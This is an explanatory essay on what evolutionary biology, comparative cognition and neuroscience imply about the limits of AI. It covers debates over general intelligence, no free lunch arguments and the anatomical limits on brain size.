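# What evolutionary biology and neuroscience can say about the limits of artificial intelligence

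## What biologists are asked to settle about AI

Before artificial intelligence (AI), the only minds anyone could study were those of humans and other animals. Evolutionary biologists, comparative psychologists and neuroscientists have studied them for more than a century, and people on opposite sides of the debate about how far AI can go now cite their findings. Some biologists argue from brains and evolutionary history that general or runaway machine intelligence is incoherent, impossible or far off. Some forecasters use the same evidence to argue that it is possible and to estimate when it will come.

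Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. A superintelligence far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised process in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines.

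Much of the present argument concerns large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of each connection. The idea came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and their scheme became the groundwork for artificial networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). The historian of science Matthew Cobb told the magazine that the scheme is "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems.

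### What biologists measure

Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, use a distinction from the biologist Niko Tinbergen to divide research on animal minds into two kinds. Proximate research covers how a behaviour works, from the stimulus through the nerve cells to the movement. Ultimate research covers how the behaviour evolved and how it contributes to survival and reproduction. Researchers in the two areas have worked separately for so long that they now mean different things by "behaviour".

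Neuroscientists mostly study proximate causes. They divide cognition into functions such as perception, memory, attention and decision-making, give an animal a task that exercises one of them, and record its brain activity as it performs the task. They also measure the brain's physical properties. According to Quanta Magazine, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, and runs on about 20 watts.

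AI forecasters also want to know how much computing the brain does, which no instrument measures directly. They count computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and its speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Estimating the brain's computation in these units requires deciding how much of a neuron's activity counts as computation. The choice matters a good deal, because an artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

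Evolutionary biologists study populations, in which a mental ability can evolve by natural selection only if individuals differ in it, inherit some of that difference, and leave more or fewer offspring because of it. Cauchoix and Chaine describe experiments on the first two conditions. Researchers bred fruit flies for good or poor learning over 15 generations and produced lines that differed markedly in learning and memory. Others bred guppies for large or small brains, got a 9% difference in relative brain size after two generations, and found that the large-brained females did better on a test of number learning, though two generations are too few to rule out non-genetic effects. The third condition is harder to test because experimenters measure cognition in the laboratory, while fitness depends on survival and reproduction in the wild. Bigger brains and better learning had drawbacks as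 well as benefits in these experiments, and nobody knows what their net effect on fitness would be in nature.

Comparative psychologists give tasks to different species to work out how animal minds are organised and how they evolved. In *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species*, for example, researchers gave ten cognitive tests and two personality tests to 120 grey mouse lemurs and 34 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs. The tests covered spatial memory, self-control and innovation, among other things. The researchers then checked whether animals that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Human scores are positively correlated in this way, and psychologists call the single statistical factor that summarises the correlations the g factor.

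Researchers in this field distrust raw scores because such scores have often misled them. For years pigeons seemed unable to learn the rule "choose the one that matches". They would learn to pick a circle after seeing a circle, then fail when the experimenter switched to new shapes or colours, which suggested that they had memorised the displays. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, trace the failure to the training method. When experimenters made the birds peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, and trained them with three stimuli instead of two, the pigeons carried the rule over to new stimuli as well as monkeys did. Adding the third stimulus raised the number of possible displays to memorise from four to twelve.

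Colombo and Scarf conclude that vertebrate species other than humans differ mainly in how carefully researchers have to arrange the test. They advise comparing specific abilities rather than "intelligence", which has no agreed scale. *Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use*, a paper on keas and crows, similarly argues that researchers learn more from the strategies a species uses than from its rank.

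### What AI researchers measure

AI researchers mostly test systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or puzzles with an answer key and a total score. *CogGym* (2026) contrasts this practice with the experiments of cognitive science. Benchmarks are good for ranking systems and tracking progress, but they are weaker evidence about how a system reached its answers. The pigeon experimenters had to find out how the birds reached their answers before they could say what the birds knew.

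*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) shows with pairs of cases that this weakness can cause errors in both directions. Dogs once appeared not to understand that a hidden object still exists, until researchers noticed that the container used to move the reward was distracting the dogs. Language models once appeared unable to add large numbers, in large part because they read text in chunks of several characters, so "100" may be one chunk while a longer number is split awkwardly into several.

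People overestimated Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues his owner gave unconsciously. Image-recognition networks have matched or beaten people at naming objects, then failed on pictures with changes too small for a person to see.

Borrowing tests from biology does not by itself solve this. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, is a respected measure of reasoning in people, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) rates it a poor measure for machines because the link between the puzzles and wider ability is specific to humans. Some researchers now use tests designed for other animals. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models laboratory tasks designed for rodents, with a numerical reward as the only feedback.

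The two traditions also mean different things by "general". Psychologists have long had a statistical definition of general intelligence, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the AI debate has made little use of it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is one attempt to join the two traditions. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on tests taken from human test batteries. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the resulting profile as jagged. The systems of 2024 and 2025 did very well on tasks that depend on knowledge but badly on others, such as storing long-term memories, so they fell short of AGI by this definition.

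Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take the opposite view in a *Nature* commentary, which Daily Nous summarises in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and conclude that AGI already exists. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about whether AGI exists.

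### What AI systems can do as of December 2026

The strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work as agents, alone or in large teams. Quanta Magazine reported that by 2025 neural networks had beaten world champions at chess and Go and could predict the structure of almost any known protein. In early 2026, according to a summary in Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues judged some systems comparable to human experts.

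AI performance is uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for a system that is superhuman in some domains and below human level in others, and that can combine great insight with errors few people would make. They expect even the most capable AI systems to sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious.

The date of a sceptical argument therefore matters. When the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote *Superintelligence is a free lunch* in 2017, he could point to separate AIs for flying planes and filtering spam. He has since added that single systems now do well at many tasks and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

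### The scale from mouse to Einstein

Hoel traces the disagreement to a picture of intelligence as a line in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of machines far more capable than people. Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, quotes the version Bostrom gave in a talk. Bostrom said that most people imagine a scale with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein or the physicist Ed Witten at the other. He proposed a longer scale, on which AI starts at zero, reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work and that of a chimpanzee after many more, then reaches the level of the village idiot and passes Witten moments later.

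*Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, notes that Bostrom took the comparison from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky gave an anatomical reason for placing all of humanity within a short stretch of the intelligence scale. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, he wrote, and their brain designs differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's.

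*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) uses invented dates to show what the spacing could mean for forecasts. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might match an average person on the first day of 2040 and Einstein on the second. This assumes that the distance between brain designs corresponds to the time AI takes to get from one level to the next, which the anatomy doesn't guarantee.

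Biologists object to ranking intelligence on a single line. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in an essay republished by Portside, compares such rankings to Aristotle's *Scala Naturae*, the ladder of creatures with humans at the top, and doubts that "the immense richness of nature fits on a single dimension". He thinks it more likely that each animal has a cognition suited to its own senses and history. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the same objection to Bostrom's graph. He says no evidence supports ranking a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale from least to most intelligent. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

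Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue on philosophical grounds that summarizing many abilities in one number requires someone to list the tasks and weight them, and that a different, equally reasonable list would give a different number.

This is a serious problem for the picture of intelligence as a line and a smaller one for the idea of superintelligence. If one system beat people at proving theorems, designing drugs, running companies and nearly everything else they care about, we could say it exceeded them without agreeing on how to weight those abilities. The picture has the bigger problem because "moments later" depends on distances along the line, and neither Bostrom nor his critics have a unit for measuring them.

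### Four kinds of claim and five views

Writers use biology to support four different kinds of claim about AI, and evidence that is good for one may be useless for another.

The easiest claim to support is that something is possible, because one existing case is enough to prove it. Bostrom uses this kind of argument, called an existence proof, when he points out that blind evolution produced human intelligence. But his example is human, so it isn't direct evidence about minds far beyond the human level or about what a machine version would cost.

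Showing that an ability is impossible is much harder than showing that it is possible. If no animal has the ability, that is only a fact about the animals that happened to evolve. To rule it out for machines, we need a reason that applies to every design an engineer might try.

A claim about a ceiling is that machines can become intelligent, but that at some level progress stops or starts to require far more resources. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggested that AI might one day hit a "wall" of growing complexity that human intelligence may face too. He said this could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent, but called the idea an informed guess. Whether a ceiling would rule out superintelligence depends on its height, because one far above the human level would leave room for it.

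Other claims concern how long AI will take or how much computing it will need. These require numbers, usually in FLOP, and can be wrong by a large factor even when the underlying claim about what is possible is right.

Five views draw on these claims:

- Intelligence is a set of adaptations to particular niches, a niche being the conditions and problems to which a species is adapted, so a mind that is good at everything makes no more sense than an animal that thrives everywhere.
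- Human brains are already close to a limit on intelligence that comes from physics and energy, and machines may run into a similar one.
- General intelligence requires a brain-like or living system, and today's computers are neither.
- The brain shows what machines can do, and an estimate of its computation in FLOP/s shows roughly how much computing they need to do it.
- Evolutionary history amounts to a computing budget, so the operations that it took to produce human intelligence give an estimate, probably a high one, of what a search for AGI would cost.

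## The view that intelligence is a set of adaptations to particular niches

Natural selection favours traits that suit a species to its environment, and a trait that helps in one environment often does harm in another. Some writers think the same is true of minds, and that human intelligence is one collection of specialised abilities among many.

Three essays set out the view. John Tooby, who wrote the first in 2015, was an anthropology professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a founder of evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind through the problems human ancestors had to solve. Erik Hoel, who wrote his in July 2017, is a neuroscientist. Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult* introduces Kevin Kelly, whose essay came out shortly before Hoel's, as the founding editor of *Wired* magazine. Kelly is not a biologist or a neuroscientist, and he relies on others for his biology.

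### Tooby's iron law

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) grants that machines can think, because people are machines that think. He objects to the idea that intelligence is a single substance that increases as neurons or transistors are added. His "iron law" is that any program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing will make it "stupid about others".

Tooby describes the brain as a bundle of specialised programs for tasks such as judging spatial relations, reading emotional expressions and avoiding contagion. He calls these programs "idiot savants". Each has to be small enough to fit in a brain, so it discards nearly all the information it receives and keeps only what matters for its own job. This makes it useless for jobs that depend on the discarded information.

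A mind becomes more capable by adding different kinds of programs, but it then has to coordinate them. It must recognise which problems each program helps with, translate between programs that store information differently, and settle conflicts between them. For example, when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep moving to safety.

Tooby concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence won't simply appear once computers have enough transistors. He does not conclude that machines will stay below the human level. Each added program lets a mind handle more problems well, though it will always handle some badly. Only a tiny share of the possible programs has ever evolved, and Tooby expects engineers to build kinds that no animal has. A large enough set of programs could therefore outperform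 people at nearly everything and still be subject to the iron law.

"Master algorithm" is also ambiguous. It can mean one program that solves every problem, or one procedure that produces the many programs needed. Natural selection is a single procedure that produced all the specialised programs Tooby describes. Developers likewise use much the same training procedure to give a large language model many skills. The iron law could be true of each finished skill without being true of the process that produces those skills.

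In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, the philosopher Oisin Deery draws a different conclusion from the same evolutionary premise. He argues that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence and are also the proper measure of it. He thinks nobody knows how to give an AI system equivalent needs, so we cannot currently build machines that are intelligent in the way evolved species are. This conclusion concerns the kind of intelligence a machine has and does not limit its performance, since a system without survival needs could still be better than any person at chemistry.

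### Kelly's five objections and Hoel's two frameworks

Kelly makes five objections to the idea of superhuman AI in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*:

- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.
- People do not have general-purpose minds, and AI systems won't either.
- Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
- No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
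- Intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires.

The claim about general-purpose minds depends most directly on evolution. Kelly writes that every living species has three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Human thinking is one specialised product of that history, suited to keeping our species alive on this planet. He accepts that engineers could build a mind that does a bit of everything, but expects it to be like a Swiss Army knife, adequate at many jobs but worse at each than a specialised tool. After 200 years of industry, there are machines that outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task.

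Kelly predicts hundreds of new kinds of mind, many of them better than ours in some respects but none better in every respect. He compares this to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He says he could be wrong and puts the probability of a runaway superhuman AI above zero.

Hoel thinks most of Kelly's objections come from one way of thinking about intelligence. In his essay, now on his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he calls it the evolutionary framework and contrasts it with a "deistic" one. In the deistic framework, intelligence is a dial that runs from a rock, through mice and people, to something close to omniscience. Hoel calls this framework "deistic" because it assumes near-omniscience is possible, and he says the label alone doesn't refute it. In the evolutionary framework, an intelligence is an adaptation to a small subset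 of all possible problems. Different minds coexist like the plants, birds and insects on the "tangled bank" Charles Darwin described at the end of *On the Origin of Species*.

His main argument is an analogy with a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. We can define such a creature, but it could not exist. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives conditions fatal to almost everything else), multiply faster than bacteria, and hunt better than a pack of orcas.

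Hoel applies the same argument to superintelligence. He says no single brain or network could do all of the following: play perfect Go, pick out two matching pixels in television static, move with agility, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination. A system that did fairly well at all of these would lose to specialists that had given up some abilities to excel at others.

### A version from AI researchers

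The view still has well-known supporters. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker continues a public argument with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. Robbins (2026) satirizes the exchange in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* and gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". Tooby similarly objected to treating intelligence as a substance.

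The most detailed recent version of this view is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), by AI researchers including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. It argues that people seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. According to the paper, walking feels easier to us than chess, even though computers mastered chess first, because evolution tuned us for movement, which our survival depended on, and not for chess. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, plays well only by human standards, since ordinary programs beat him. Other animals have abilities we lack, such as echolocation.

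Some proponents of this view cite the finding from ecology that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They expect the same of AI, and doubt that a system built to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would predict the structures as well as one built only for that.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this argument in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. They argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

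People can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems, but this is not very informative, because the same would be true of any mind, however capable. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern to find and no use to anyone. The problems people can handle include those of algebra, surgery and aircraft design, none of which our ancestors needed for survival.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. A system that met this definition and kept what it learned would be close to a superintelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" and the hope that one uniform network will do everything, but they do not claim that machines will remain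 less capable than people.

### What the no free lunch theorem proves

Hoel appeals to the no free lunch theorem, as do Goldfeder and colleagues. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a well-known version in 1997. According to the theorem, all learning or search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on others by the same total amount.

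A small example shows why. Suppose a bird has eaten many red berries, all of them safe, and now finds two more, A and B. Each is either safe or toxic, so there are four possibilities. One predictor guesses that both are safe because the old ones were. A contrarian guesses that both are toxic, and a third predictor guesses that A is safe and B is toxic. The table shows how many guesses each predictor gets right.

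| What A and B are | Guess: safe, safe | Guess: toxic, toxic | Guess: safe, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| safe, toxic | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| toxic, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| toxic, toxic | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining option, guessing that A is toxic and B is safe, also averages one correct guess, because any guess about a berry is right in two of the four rows. With *n* new berries there are 2ⁿ possibilities, and each guess is right in half of them, so every predictor averages *n*/2 correct guesses. The bird's experience doesn't improve its average because possibilities that break the pattern get as much weight as those that continue it.

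The tie depends on weighting the possibilities equally. If there is instead a 70% chance that both berries are safe and a 10% chance of each of the other three possibilities, the predictor that guesses that both are safe averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6 correct guesses. The contrarian averages 0.4, and the predictor that splits its guesses averages 1. The predictors' averages differ whenever one answer is more likely than the other for either berry.

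### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built an unequal weighting into their 2007 definition of universal intelligence. They score an agent π as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can generate and whose total reward has a fixed upper limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments have small values of K. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one-millionth.

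This weighting breaks the tie between the bird's predictors. A program for a world where red berries are always safe will usually be shorter than one for a world where they turn toxic on a certain day, because the second program must also specify the day. Worlds that need longer programs count for less, so an agent that expects simple patterns to continue will usually score higher than a contrarian.

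Hoel treats the formula as a precise version of the deistic dial. He says that even Einstein would score low on it, because most possible problems resemble spotting matching pixels, which people do badly. But the formula gives almost no weight to most of these problems, so the score depends mainly on how well people do in simple environments, which nobody has calculated. An exact calculation is impossible because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language.

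Hoel is right that no one can build an agent with the highest possible score. That agent, which Hutter named AIXI, would need unlimited computing power. But the agents that someone could build could still differ greatly in their scores.

### From the theorem to a principle

Hoel says he does not want to rely on the theorem's mathematics, because it covers all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are. He instead proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering, which holds that improving a system for one purpose makes it worse for others. He expects the principle to apply more strongly when environments are more varied and change faster.

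The principle may be true in many cases, but the theorem is poor evidence for it. Under the theorem, learners tie only in a world where the past is no guide to the future. Natural selection could not produce adaptations in such a world, because traits that helped the parents would be no more likely than others to help the offspring. The niche view therefore assumes a world with lasting patterns, and in such a world one learner can be better than another across a great many problems.

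The principle therefore needs evidence of its own. Hoel cites work by Julian Togelius, who designs AI systems that play computer games. Togelius compared simple game-playing programs and found that none did well across the full set of games, although the games were fairly similar. Hoel also notes that networks trained for one task did badly on another. Both findings describe the systems of the time, and Hoel now accepts that single AI agents can do very well at multiple tasks.

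Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among an infinite number of tasks, the share for each falls to zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This is a good argument against a machine that has to master every computable task separately. It is weaker for tasks that have something in common, because practice at one can then help with the others, just as someone who has learned to read does not have to learn again for each new book.

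Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a network on several related tasks can improve its performance. Such training can also reduce performance, an effect called negative transfer, when the tasks compete for the network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its connections. A generalist network's loss in performance therefore depends on the tasks and the network's size, and engineers can measure it in each case.

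Even if the principle is true, it doesn't rule out superintelligence. Hoel argues that no system can perform every function perfectly, and Kelly that no system can match every specialist. But a superintelligence would only have to be far better than people at nearly all the cognitive tasks that matter. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to make this point. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, but any major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, and so is the better player. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person by being better on every dimension.

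A reader of the post objected that we know which skills a centre fielder needs but understand less well what makes up intelligence. That gap in understanding makes it hard to verify that a machine is ahead on every dimension, but it is no reason to think a machine couldn't be.

### Where trade-offs begin

A reader's comment under Hoel's essay replies most directly to the principle. People are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite the no free lunch theorems, and it is easy to write a program that is useless at everything. The reader suggests that there may be a frontier at which a mind can improve at one thing only by getting worse at another. A mind that has not reached it can improve at some things without getting worse at others. Trade-offs would then eventually limit AI, but that limit could be far above the human level, just as the speed of light limits machines that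 are already very fast by human standards.

Chess and Go show that the best human performance at a task can fall well short of what is possible. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. These are single tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether one system can excel at many.

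The blog Noahpinion raises the possibility that humans are already near the theoretical maximum in a few other abilities, such as finding patterns in sparse data and making judgements based on them. If so, AI could far exceed the best mathematicians at mathematics without seeming much wiser in conversation than a thoughtful person.

The same reader of Hoel's essay adds that software is more flexible than a body. A program can take on one configuration for planning a route and another for proving a theorem, whereas an orca cannot become a bacterium when conditions change. The system must still store each configuration and choose the right one, which is the coordination problem that Tooby described. Engineers already build networks that do this. Goldfeder and colleagues describe models that send each query to a specialised subset of their connections, and they accept that a system that handles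 both proteins and laundry might match the specialists this way. They count such models as evidence for specialisation, which is reasonable as an account of how the models work internally, but to a user each model is one system that does many things well.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* (Kaura, 2017) is a longer reply to Kelly and Hoel. Kaura, a blogger, agrees that no mind can be infinitely intelligent or perfectly general, and that artificial minds will eventually face trade-offs too. But the trade-offs we know about come from animals, and many of them result from being an organism. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy its owner can find, and it evolved to leave descendants rather than to understand the world. In a social species, being likeable can be more useful than being right, because a popular individual can benefit from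 other people's intelligence. An engineer could leave out much of what a brain needs for these purposes and use the resources for something else.

Kaura also questions whether human mental abilities trade off against each other, as the principle would suggest. The positive correlations between abilities that underlie the g factor are evidence against such trade-offs, and some people with savant skills have no notable impairment elsewhere.

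The essay also uses the superorganism as an argument against Hoel. No individual person can live everywhere, but human civilisation has settled almost every kind of place on Earth and can displace nearly any other organism. People could, for example, remove all the tardigrades from a square kilometre, which tardigrades could not do to people. Civilisation achieves this with millions of overlapping minds that communicate through slow, vague language. Kaura expects an artificial system to combine specialised parts more efficiently.

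The comparison partly supports the niche view, because civilisation gets its range from people who specialise and from tools made for particular jobs. One of Kaura's readers argued that if minds have to be assembled from many specialised parts, AI will improve gradually as people improve each part, but accepted that such systems would still overtake us.

Some proven limits do apply to every possible design, including a superintelligence. Another reader, with a background in statistics, pointed out that no method can sort a list of *N* items by comparing them in fewer than roughly *N* log *N* steps, and that only so much can be learned from a fixed amount of noisy data. But each of these limits concerns a particular problem, and neither shows that people are near the best possible performance overall. Kaura concludes that evidence from organic minds does not show where an artificial mind's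 trade-offs would begin.

Hoel stands by his principle in an undated note at the end of his essay, despite what he has conceded about newer systems. He doubts that AI will have the "genie-like properties" that Bostrom attributes to superintelligence. His view of the danger has changed more. In 2017 he thought that people had radically overblown the risk from superintelligent AI. In *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*, an EconTalk interview with the economist Russ Roberts, he argues that we should treat AI as a threat to the whole species. In September 2026 he published an essay whose subtitle calls for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines". He can consistently doubt that AI will have genie-like properties and still consider it a threat, since a machine doesn't have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous to them.

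## The view that human brains are close to a limit on intelligence

One of Hoel's readers suggested that trade-offs between abilities might begin only far above the human level. Some neuroscientists who study the anatomy of large brains think there is a much nearer limit. They argue that a brain made of neurons gains less and less from extra size or speed, and that human brains are near the point where the gains stop.

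People often conflate the claims that brains are efficient for their design, that evolution could not make human brains much more capable, and, most boldly, that no system of any kind could be much more intelligent than a person. Writers cite the same anatomical studies for all three, but even a brain that is very efficient for its design may tell us little about other designs.

### Why a bigger brain needs more wiring

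A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon and passes them to other neurons at contact points called synapses. The neocortex is the folded outer part of a mammal's brain. Its grey matter contains cell bodies and local wiring. The white matter underneath is mostly long axons, many of them insulated by a fatty layer called myelin.

Hofman (2014) explains in *Evolution of the human brain* that a network of U units needs U(U − 1) links if every unit has a direct link to every other unit. Ten units need 90 links, a hundred need 9,900 and a thousand need 999,000, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of links.

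Wiring takes up space and pushes neurons further apart, so signals take longer to arrive. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) estimates this delay for a fully connected network, in which *n* neurons make about *n*² connections. If each connection needs a fixed amount of space, the network's volume grows with *n*² and its width with *n*^(2/3). At a given signal speed, the delay also grows with *n*^(2/3). About 10,000 neurons can be fully connected with a delay of around a millisecond. The delay would be about 50 milliseconds for a fully connected mouse neocortex, with about 10 million neurons, and several seconds for a fully connected human neocortex, with about 10 billion.

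Real brains avoid most of this delay by having few long-distance connections. In Wen and Chklovskii's model, neurons connect densely with their neighbours and each sends one axon to a distant region. The delay over these long axons grows only with the square root of the number of neurons. It is about 20 milliseconds in humans and 0.6 milliseconds in mice, though these estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can travel between any two modules in about two steps.

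Larger brains still devote a greater share of their volume to long-distance wiring, or white matter, which leaves a smaller share for processing signals. Hofman reports that white matter grows as roughly the 4/3 power of grey matter, so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.5. White matter makes up 6% of the neocortex in hedgehogs and more than 40% in humans. The exact rate is uncertain. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives a power of 1.18 for monkeys, apes and humans, which lowers the multiple to about 2.3.

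### Why thicker or thinner axons don't solve the problem

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they use more energy and take up more space. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. In axons with myelin, speed rises in proportion to width, but an axon twice as wide still takes up four times as much space over the same distance. If the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain grew enough to keep both connectivity and delay constant as brains got bigger, it would push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

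Thinner axons would save space, but they send false signals. An axon carries a signal by opening ion channels, which are proteins that let charged atoms through its membrane. Heat also makes individual channels open at random. These random openings can set off a false signal in a thin axon, but in a thick one they are too small a share of the total to matter.

Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated this noise. An axon 0.2 micrometres wide produced about one false signal a second. The rate rises exponentially as axons get thinner, and communication breaks down below about 0.1 micrometres. The noise also disturbed the timing of real signals, which lost about a quarter of their information over the first two millimetres. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable. Typical axons in grey matter are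 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres wide, according to Karbowski (2014) in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, so evolution has little room to make them thinner.

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick combined several of these constraints in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*. They assumed that a signal takes two milliseconds to cross a synapse and travels along axons at ten metres per second. They compared three brains, each with 10¹⁵ synapses and a different number of connections per element. With more connections per element, a signal needs fewer steps to reach any part of the brain, but the extra wiring makes the brain larger.

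| Connections per element | Steps needed | Brain diameter | Time at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (like a real brain) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 10¹⁵ (full connection) | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The brain with realistic wiring is by far the fastest of the three, which is good evidence that brains are efficient for their design, at least at the task in the model. Cochrane and colleagues treat intelligence as the speed at which a brain can compare incoming signals with its stored memories. A brain could be close to the best possible speed for these comparisons and still have room to improve at reasoning, which also depends on what it does with the memories.

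### Hofman's estimate of the largest useful brain

Hofman uses these trends to estimate the size at which a primate brain would stop benefiting from growth. He gives two figures, both based on the geometry of the cortex.

The smaller figure is from a 1984 model by Prothero and Sundsten. A large cortex has to fold to fit inside the skull, and the wiring of each fold reaches the white matter below through an opening they called the gyral window. More folding adds surface area but makes each fold narrower. In their model, the total area of these openings peaks at a brain volume of about 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex would keep growing but the total area of the openings would shrink.

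Hofman's own model concerns the parts of the brain outside the neocortex, such as the cerebellum and brain stem. The neocortex makes up a larger share of the brain in primates with larger brains. Hofman extended this trend to brain sizes that no primate has reached and subtracted the predicted neocortex from the whole brain. The remainder, which he calls subcortical volume, peaks at a brain size of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and falls to zero at about 8,750. He infers that a primate brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, because larger brains would be worse at integrating information.

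A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, so the gyral window peaks at about 2.1 times our brain size, and subcortical volume at about 2.6 times. Hofman's model therefore leaves room for a brain more than twice as large as ours, which is a lot considering that our ancestors' brains tripled in size over about 2.5 million years. Hofman nevertheless writes that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence".

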